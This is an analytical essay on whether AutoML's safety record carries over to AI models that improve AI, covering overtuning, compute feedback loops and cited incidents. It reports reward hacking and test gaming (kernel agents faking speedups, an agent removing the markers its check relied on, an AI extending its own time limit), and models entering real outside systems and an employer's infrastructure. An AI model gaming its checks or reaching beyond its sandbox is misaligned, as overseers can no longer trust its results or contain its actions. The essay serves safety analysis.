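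If AutoML's record does not apply to models that can do research, the relevant record is much shorter. Suppose such models had been improving other models for two years without serious harm. Under Laplace's rule, the risk of serious harm in the third year would be one in four. Nearly all of that figure would come from the rule's starting assumption, because two years is too little experience to change it much.

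## Whether the AutoML record was free of incidents

Estimates based on a clean record start from zero accidents, a count that is right for AutoML only if "accident" means serious harm to people. Researchers have documented many smaller faults, including searches that scored well in ways that defeated the purpose of the score. How much these faults weaken the inductive argument depends on whether people reliably catch them and whether the faults get worse as the systems doing the improving become more capable.

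### What would count as an incident

The strictest definition of an incident counts only catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses that word for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population. Nobody attributes harm on that scale to AutoML, so its record is clean by this definition. Asbestos would pass the same test, however, so passing it is weak evidence of safety.

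A broader definition includes harm to particular people, such as a car crash or an unfair refusal of a loan. No well-known case of such harm has been attributed to automated tuning, but one would be hard to recognise. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI harmed someone or nearly did, according to Grey and Segerie. An AutoML search may have tuned some of the models involved, but a crash report describes the car, and its author may not know what software chose the learning rate. Even if no cases were filed under "AutoML", that would be weak evidence about how often tuned models hurt people.

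The broadest definition of an incident also includes unintended behaviour that people noticed before it hurt anyone. Such incidents are common, and they also count under the rules for proven-in-use components.

A lack of reported incidents means little unless people report their failures, and AI researchers often haven't. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions by people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Most such stories had spread only by word of mouth, because a researcher whose search exploits a bug usually sees it as a nuisance, fixes it and reruns the experiment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 more from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented.

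Outsiders know even less about self-improvement inside leading AI companies. Chen and colleagues point out that they can observe it only through what the companies publish, and that the companies disclose the least about their most advanced work.

### Faults in ordinary AutoML

The best-measured fault in AutoML is that a search can pick a network that scored well partly by luck. The factory's search picked the network that labelled 93.1% of the validation photographs correctly, but some networks do well partly because those particular photographs suit them. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to pick such a network.

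Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied cases in which a search gives up a good configuration for one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. They measured the share of the possible gain that this loses:

relative overtuning = (final error − best error) / (first error − best error)

All three are error rates on new data. The "best" is the lowest among the configurations that led on validation at some point in the search. Suppose the first configuration has an error rate of 10%, the best has 7% and the search ends with one at 7.6%. The search has lost 0.6 points of a possible three-point gain, or a fifth. If it ends at 10.5%, the result is above 1, and the user would have done better to keep the first configuration.

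Schneider and colleagues reanalysed data from seven large studies, leaving out runs in which tuning could barely have helped. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, but about 10% scored above 1. Overtuning was almost absent from one study and affected more than half the runs in two others. Researchers have known about it since at least 1997, yet *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) still calls it an open problem. It is usually mild, and a user can detect it by testing the final model on fresh data.

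A search can also weaken a model in ways that its score doesn't measure. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten architecture-search methods with seven hand-designed ones. The searched networks were often more accurate on ordinary photographs, but they were easier to fool with changes too small for a person to see. On CIFAR-10, these changes made them choose their second most likely label more than 90% of the time, and their least likely label more than 75%. Out of 1,000 photographs, altered versions of more than 300 fooled seven searched networks, but fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones.

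Pang and colleagues suggest that this happens because searches save computing power by judging each candidate before it has finished training. This favours networks that learn quickly, and the errors of such networks change smoothly when their parameters or inputs change slightly. The smoothness helps training find better parameters, but it also helps an attacker find changes to a photograph that cause errors. Making the search favour more robust designs reduced the problem, but it made the networks less accurate and the search slower.

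These attacks were staged and hurt nobody. But the study appeared about five years after Zoph and Le's controller, and the accuracy scores had not revealed the weakness. Companies could have installed vulnerable networks in the meantime without knowing it.

On energy use, critics overestimated the harm. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) put the emissions from one architecture search at 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 284 tonnes. Google had run the search, which produced the Evolved Transformer, a language-model design. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues recalculated the figure from the actual search procedure, hardware and data centre. Their result was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower and less than the emissions from three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New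 York.

The new design then saved 48 tonnes of emissions in the development of a single chatbot, 15 times what the search had emitted. Most of these researchers worked for Google, so they were judging their own employer, but they had records that outsiders lacked. A follow-up paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), reported that all machine learning used less than 15% of Google's energy.

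### Searches that gamed their scores

Overtuning is a matter of luck, whereas specification gaming exploits a flaw in the measure itself.

Lehman and colleagues describe several cases involving GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and scoring each changed program by how many tests it passes. Given a broken sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and the other candidates received perfect scores. The researchers became suspicious when many perfect scores appeared at once and found the cause by inspecting the programs.

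GenProg works on ordinary software, but evolved neural networks did similar things. In one experiment, networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best ones ignored nearly all the information about the objects. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. They fixed this by randomising the order.

In one case, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Ofria varied the inputs, but the programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking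 each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

None of these programs could form a plan or understand that it was being tested, but random changes and selection were enough to defeat two versions of the test. AutoML's narrow scope did not prevent specification gaming, but it limited the damage, in these cases mostly to wasted computing and researchers' time.

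### Language models that search for better AI

Some recent systems use language models to improve AI. The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with two universities, proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. Most of its faults involved the limits on its experiments rather than a score. When some experiments ran past their time limit, it edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Dharna and colleagues reproduce one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four.

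*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in another run the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until the researchers stepped in. The system also filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving a copy of its work at every training step. Both faults look more like careless programming than attempts to get around a rule. There was little protection against either because the system ran with "minimal direct sandboxing", so its code was barely isolated from the rest of the computer.

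Several other systems write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on graphics processors. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train and run AI, so these systems are a direct case of AI improving AI. The kernels are usually scored on speed, provided that they give the right answer.

Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. Outside programmers found that some of its reported speedups were false, and the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. *CUDA Agent* (2026) cites the same problem as a reason its own design guards against gaming.

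*Kevin* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, a popular test for kernels. The test ran a correct program first and then let the new kernel reuse the same memory. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already there. Running the new kernel first fixed the flaw. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system made its kernels appear 18 times faster by moving work to where the timer didn't measure it. The paper warns that people often have to inspect the code carefully to detect such tricks.

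The best figures come from the chip company Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which ran AI agents on 235 kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for gaming the score. Some kernels saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Others replaced the function that measured the time. Some included machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer could not inspect by reading the source code.

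Lin and colleagues responded with automatic checks, a language model that reviews every submission, and human review of any kernel proposed as a new baseline. They also banned a technique for running work in parallel because it made cheating too easy, so even legitimate kernels can no longer use it.

A kernel can be unsafe even if it wasn't written to exploit flaws in its tests. In *KernelArmor* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 produced a kernel that ran 6.4 times faster, but a safety checker rejected it before anyone used it because a calculation would overflow on very large inputs. A similar kind of error caused the Ariane 5 failure.

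The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to recursive self-improvement because it is a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent sometimes claimed to have used a software tool when it had not. Researchers added markers that appeared only when it used a tool, and scored new versions on how rarely they made false claims. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one version got a high score by removing the markers that the check relied on, without solving the problem. Another version made some real progress. Gaming the score was more frequent when the agent could see the code that scored it, but hiding that code did not eliminate the problem.

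The most worrying result comes from an experiment on Hyperagents, a system whose improver can rewrite both a working agent and its own method of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Roesner and Kohno deliberately corrupted the system's tasks so that they were easier to complete without checking the identity of websites. The improver added a standing instruction to skip that check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after the researchers had gone back to clean ones. A grid search can't pass on an instruction like this, because it carries nothing over to the next search.

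### Whether the faults are getting worse

These faults did little harm, and many were simple to fix. Defenders can say that people caught and fixed them, as in ordinary engineering, but that is true only of the documented faults, and a fault that nobody noticed would not have been documented.

There is also direct evidence that routine checks miss many changes in behaviour. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a coding agent's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed its behaviour, while purpose-built tests rejected 59.9%. Not every such change is harmful, but a developer who relied on the existing tests would have missed most of them.

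Critics can say that the faults all arise because the improver optimizes a measure that only approximates what people want. The evidence for this is strong, since the same problem appears in grid searches, evolved programs and language models. Critics also say that more capable improvers find more inventive ways to exploit the measure, but the evidence for that is mixed.

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the game NetHack that had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. Its rewards came partly from a language model's judgement of its progress. The agent stayed on the first level, ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring program counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game better.

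But greater ability can also make an agent less likely to exploit a glitch. A Minecraft agent found a glitch that gave it credit for items it hadn't made, and so never learned to make the tools it needed. A version trained on the opening minutes of human games was better at making basic items and did not get stuck on the glitch, probably because real tools led to larger rewards later.

The older cases also make it hard to argue that gaming has become more inventive. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write programs, found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered it. GenProg had used the same idea years earlier when it deleted the target files, though that took less technical skill. Ofria's programs, which had no intelligence, also evaded a test.

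There are too few comparable cases to establish a trend. Researchers collected most of them because they were surprising, so these cases can't show how often gaming occurs. Nvidia's 14.5% is a real rate, but no earlier system was tested on the same problems with the same checks. The general models that broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026 aren't comparable, because they were not searching for better AI. Researchers could measure a trend by giving older and newer models the same kernel problems and checking every submission with equal care. They would also need to estimate how many tricks their checks missed, since detected gaming could fall because the models cheated less or because they hid it better.

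## How far today's research models go beyond AutoML

Critics attribute AutoML's safety to its narrow scope, which some but not all of the systems that now improve AI share. The two kinds are easiest to tell apart by who makes each decision and what the software can access.

The table compares classic AutoML with two newer kinds of system. In language-model-guided code search, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and a fixed test scores each version. In the other, a research-capable model works with tools such as a command line.

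| | Classic AutoML | Language-model-guided code search | Research-capable model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the search space? | A person lists the options or building blocks | A person picks the code to change, and the model can write almost anything there | Largely the model, within an aim that a person sets |
| Who sets the score? | A person | A person | Usually a person, though the model sometimes builds its own tests |
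| What can the system change? | A model's settings, structure or training pipeline | The chosen code | Code, data, experiments and sometimes a company's shared software |
| What can it reach outside the experiment? | Nothing | Nothing, if its isolation holds | Whatever its tools and permissions allow, sometimes including the internet |
| How long does it run unattended? | Minutes to weeks | Hours to days | Minutes to days, often with human help along the way |

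The length of time a system runs unattended does little to distinguish today's research models from AutoML. AutoML-Zero typically ran for five days without human direction, which was safe because it only did arithmetic.

### Code search with a fixed score

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that scores each version. AlphaEvolve prompts Google's Gemini models for edits, then runs and scores each edited program. It picks promising versions from a database of earlier ones to edit next. Google has used it on some of the code that trains Gemini.

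Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released a smaller system called autoresearch in 2026. It gives a coding agent a single file of code that trains a small language model. The agent edits the file, trains for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the new model predicts held-out text better. It can run roughly 100 of these experiments in a night.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a similar system for machine-learning competitions. The language model can draft a new program, improve or debug an existing one, or combine two. Each program runs in a sandbox, and an evaluator scores its predictions against answers the model can't see. The search stops after 12 hours on one graphics processor.

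The developers also trained the model on the results of earlier searches. With the same search procedure, this raised its average medal rate on a set of competitions from 39% to 61%. Zoph and Le's controller also learned from its scores, but only to pick good filter sizes and connections. The model in *Frontis-MA1* got better at writing programs, and the skill carried over to a different set of problems, where the share of runs that matched the best known result rose from 50% to 70%.

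All three systems keep AutoML's loop and a score that a person wrote, but the search space has changed much more. A language model can write a program that deletes files or opens a network connection, which neither Zoph and Le's controller nor AutoML-Zero could do. A system like Frontis-MA1 depends on its sandbox to prevent such harm, and people can build or configure a sandbox badly.

Autoresearch depends even more on how its user sets it up. Its improver is a general coding agent with access to a command line. The rule against editing other files is only a written instruction, which nothing enforces unless the user also restricts the agent's permissions.

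### Handing over the whole task

In an experiment that any outsider could repeat, Conitzer used ordinary user access to ask a model to train from scratch the largest language model it could in its current environment. The prompt gave no real detail on how to proceed, but the model carried out every step and produced a small language model. When Conitzer asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated various changes, apparently with some success.

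The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer mainly concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, and does not take the trial as evidence of radically new ideas. Still, the work was divided differently than in AutoML. The factory's engineer had to define the grid and the test before the search could begin, whereas Conitzer left choices of that kind to the model.

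Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the code merged at the company passed 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share is based on lines of code, so it doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did. The company's research tests are more informative.

In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was.

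Another test left much more to the agents. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Agents running on Claude closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours.

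The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a high score on the rubric did not fully solve the underlying problem.

Anthropic's most telling example of this wider scope is a debugging task with no score to optimize. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Trying one setting after another is much like a hyperparameter search, but Claude was doing it on live systems that the rest of the company was using.

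### Choosing experiments

These examples come from a company describing its own product. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more controlled test of one research skill, designing experiments and learning from the results. It has eight machine-learning tasks on subjects such as curating training data and protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Every run used the same coding agent, so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the result. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

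Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and models were compared with the best attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, which is equivalent to matching the best expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between tasks. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of only 0.03.

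AutoML also chooses its next experiment, but from options that a person has defined. Opus 5.5 had to come up with the options itself, and it used them more efficiently than specialists did. Most of the models' ideas were still familiar, however. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined known components in a new way, and some changed the structure of a component. None contained a component that does not exist in the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

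This supports the view that current models do more of what AutoML did. Older models fit it especially well, since they typically spent their time on hyperparameter sweeps of their first valid submission. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. If such work counts as AutoML when a model does it, so does much of what human researchers do.

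Every task came with a clear score, which research problems often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the score on four tasks, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favours the experts, who had seen the score. Without the score, the model built its own test sets, often from public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden examples. A grid search can't do this, because it needs a person to supply the score.

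The models had at least one weakness that AutoML users will recognise. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, so a lucky run could mislead it, as happens in overtuning. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

### How long models can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

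Some AutoML searches ran for much longer than 27 hours, but they repeated the same step throughout. A task that takes a person 27 hours usually involves many different decisions, and a model that completes it alone makes all of them without anyone's approval, so the time horizon is a rough measure of how much discretion people could hand over.

The growth rate is more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate, and in an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had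 measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Models also do less well in ordinary use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data on AI performance at OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or contractor could finish in two hours. Work inside a company often requires knowledge that a newcomer doesn't have.

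Models are weakest where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its employees when given real work from the group.

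Anthropic found something similar in its own researchers' decisions. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked Claude models for the next step without showing them what happened later. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

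Today's research models can take over much of the work between choosing a problem and judging its solution, though they are less good at the choosing and judging. Their scope is still far wider than AutoML's ever was. Poor judgement doesn't make a model safer the way a small search space does, because a model with access to a computing cluster can still act on its bad judgement.

### Reaching outside the experiment

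Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reported four such cases. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to conceal anything in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

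A hyperparameter search has no action for getting into another system, so accidentally connecting the factory's search program to the internet would have changed nothing. The same kind of mistake had consequences with the Claude models because they could recognise a way into another system and use it.

These were security tests in which breaking into systems was part of the task, and the models were not doing AI research. The tests are therefore poor evidence that a model looking for a better learning rate would attack anyone. They do show that general models of the kind companies use for research can reach beyond a test when its isolation fails, and that telling a model it is in a simulation is no substitute for isolating it.

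In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20, after discovering this, it shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave few details of either event, so it is hard to say how much they reveal about ordinary research work. But no AutoML search is known to have caused a security problem that forced its owner to shut down the system it ran on.

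### What people still decide

Defenders of the inductive argument can point to real continuity with AutoML. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its coding agents wrote was high-level planning. Even when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of cases.

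OpenAI's later figures show that the agents' abilities are uneven. By November 2026, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

People also still control the computing power. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and the company restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, though researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. The factory's engineer had the same kind of control over how many training runs to pay for.

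Much of the agents' work is searching for changes that improve a fixed score. Claude got its 52-fold speedup by repeatedly rewriting code, running it and timing it, with the goal and the checks set in advance. Narayanan's phrase "glorified hyperparameter search" fairly describes the method, although a hyperparameter search could not have rewritten the code.

If human approval kept AutoML safe, it could also keep research-capable models safe, even though their scope is much wider. But this protection weakens if the work grows faster than people's capacity to check it, which has begun to happen at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck.

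Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes too. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website before they reached users. Claude's review is a useful addition to human review but would be a poor replacement for it, because it would have missed the other two-thirds and because a model reviewing its own code may overlook the same problems it overlooked when writing it.

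### Which systems still belong with AutoML

Grid search, Bayesian optimization and ordinary architecture search still count as AutoML, even when they tune the largest language models. Tuning a more capable model doesn't give the search program any new actions, so AutoML's safety record still applies to the search, though not to every model it helps to build.

AutoML's safety record applies only in part to AlphaEvolve and Frontis-MA1. They have a fixed score and a narrow job, but they write general-purpose code, so their safety depends on isolation that AutoML-Zero did not need. After testing the sandbox, an inspector could reasonably treat AutoML's record as some evidence that they are safe. The record is similar evidence for Autoresearch if its agent can touch only the training file, and much weaker evidence if the agent has free access to its owner's computer.

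A research-capable model with access to live clusters, shared code or the internet is outside the class of systems that AutoML's safety record covers. People may still choose its aim and approve its results, but its search space and what it can affect are unlike anything in that record. The same model can be inside or outside the class, depending on the access it is given. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn blocked the tested model from running experiment code itself, had monitors check its requests, and limited its experiments to one chip. It could still use the internet, so it had wider access than AutoML did. If those limits were removed and the model were given a company's cluster, its good behaviour in the test would be weak evidence about what it would do there.

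## Whether improvements to AI feed the next improvement

Critics also say AutoML was safe because its gains did not compound. Isolation and limited permissions restrict what a research-capable model can do in one run, but they have little bearing on whether gains compound, which depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose a first improvement speeds up AI research by g. If part of that gain reaches the improver, it leads to a second gain of rg, then a third of r²g, and so on. The number r is the size of each gain relative to the one before, the same quantity that Yudkowsky called k. When r is below 1, the gains add up to a fixed total:

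total gain = g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit in the model. The table takes a first gain of 10%.

| r | First three gains | Total after ten rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 0%, 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 10%, 3%, 0.9% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 1.1 | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | 159% | None |

At r = 0.3, all the feedback together adds only 4.3 percentage points to the first gain. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research, or even that some of the speedup feeds back, is therefore not evidence of runaway improvement. At r = 1.1 the gains grow each round, but the early rounds look much like steady progress. Someone whose measurements were off by two or three percentage points could not detect the growth after three rounds.

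The series doesn't account for how long each round takes, so ten rounds could take ten weeks or a decade. The series also holds r fixed, although r could fall as the easy improvements run out or rise as AI takes over more of the work.

For r to be much above zero, the improved system has to make the improver better, and a better improver has to find noticeably better improvements.

### Why architecture search did not compound

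Zoph and Le's search did not meet the first condition. Its best network classified photographs with an error rate of 3.65%, but it could not choose filter sizes for the next network, so its accuracy did not help the search design better ones.

Later work suggests that the second condition failed too. In 2018 Hieu Pham and colleagues published a method called ENAS, in which the candidate networks share parameters instead of each training from scratch. The search needed about a thousandth of the computation, and one graphics processor could finish it in less than a day. The best network had an error rate of 3.54%, only slightly lower than Zoph and Le's. Adding a human-designed training technique, which blanks out a random patch of each training photograph, lowered the error to 2.89%.

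In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) kept the shared parameters but picked designs at random. Their networks averaged 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, against 2.76% for DARTS, a leading search method. On a standard language-modelling test, random search gave the best result of any architecture search at the time.

*NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang et al., 2020) compared eight search methods on five image datasets, measuring how far each method's networks beat the average of networks drawn at random from the same search space. Many methods barely beat it. In one popular search space, nearly all the designs had similar accuracy, and training tricks mattered more than which design the search picked. Good results were therefore owed mostly to the people who had designed the search space and written the training recipe.

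If random choice does about as well as a trained controller, a better controller can't add much. So r would probably have stayed close to zero even if someone had found a way to feed the winning networks back into the search. That is reassuring about architecture search, but it also means AutoML's record contains almost no examples of compounding.

Some later searches produced larger savings. Using the Evolved Transformer to develop one chatbot saved 15 times the emissions that the search for it had produced. Google could have run 15 more searches without emitting more than it had saved, but searching the same space again would probably have produced similar designs.

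Systems built on language models come closer to meeting both conditions. Frontis-MA1 was trained on the results of its earlier searches, and its medal rate rose from 39% to 61%. That rise measures g. Measuring r would require running new searches with the improved model, training it on those results, and measuring the second rise.

### What AlphaEvolve saved

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose edits to code, and some of those edits have sped up Gemini's own training. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel in that training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It had also sped up another widely used kernel by up to 32.5% and found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

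These savings are worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but they would compound very little. If Google put all of the 1% and the 0.7% into more searches of the same kind, it could do 1.7% more searching. If savings rose in proportion to searching, the next round of savings would be 1.7% larger than it would otherwise have been. That makes r about 0.017 and the total gain about 1.73% instead of 1.7%. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each turn of the loop took months.

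This estimate covers only computing power, though. AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers spent optimizing a kernel from months to days. Saving researchers' time could have a much larger effect, but estimating it requires a model of how research turns labour into progress.

### Effort and diminishing returns

Epoch AI and Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have adapted a model that economists use for research in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing power buys, and let E be research effort. The model is:

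growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves. In the long run, each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency.

If AI does all the research, better software also makes the researchers more effective, so E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, if the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 8.5 months and a year, and progress slows. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 20 months. No real process does that, but in the model each doubling is faster than the last only if λ/β is above 1.

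Epoch AI and Forethought have both looked for evidence on that ratio and consider a value above 1 possible, but the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields. An automated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives one set of figures for a leading lab: yearly growth rates of about 1.3 for experimental computing power, 0.85 for research staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, input grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives a ratio of about 0.96, just under 1.

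However, a software-only loop does not produce more chips. AI can multiply the labour, which is a third of the input, but the other two-thirds stay fixed. That cuts the ratio to about 0.32, and the process levels off.

### Whether experiments cap the loop

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls limited computing power one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could drive runaway AI progress. Testing ideas for new AI methods takes a lot of computing power, so beyond some point additional researchers may have none left for their experiments.

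The size of the problem depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour L and computing power K matter equally to begin with, effort is:

E = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table keeps K fixed at 1 and shows how much effort rises when AI multiplies the labour. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so the table uses the limiting form there, E = √(L × K).

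| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

At 0.5, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double the effort. This is the same kind of ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, but the economic model usually assumes that each discovery makes the next one harder.

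Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour could readily replace computing power. In the version that allowed for the growing size of the best models, labour and computing power were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other.

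The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a fixed stock of chips can run a growing number of useful experiments, because better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. Forethought relies on this in arguing that there are plausible ways around the bottleneck. If researchers can't trust an idea until it works at the scale of the largest models, the savings disappear as those models grow.

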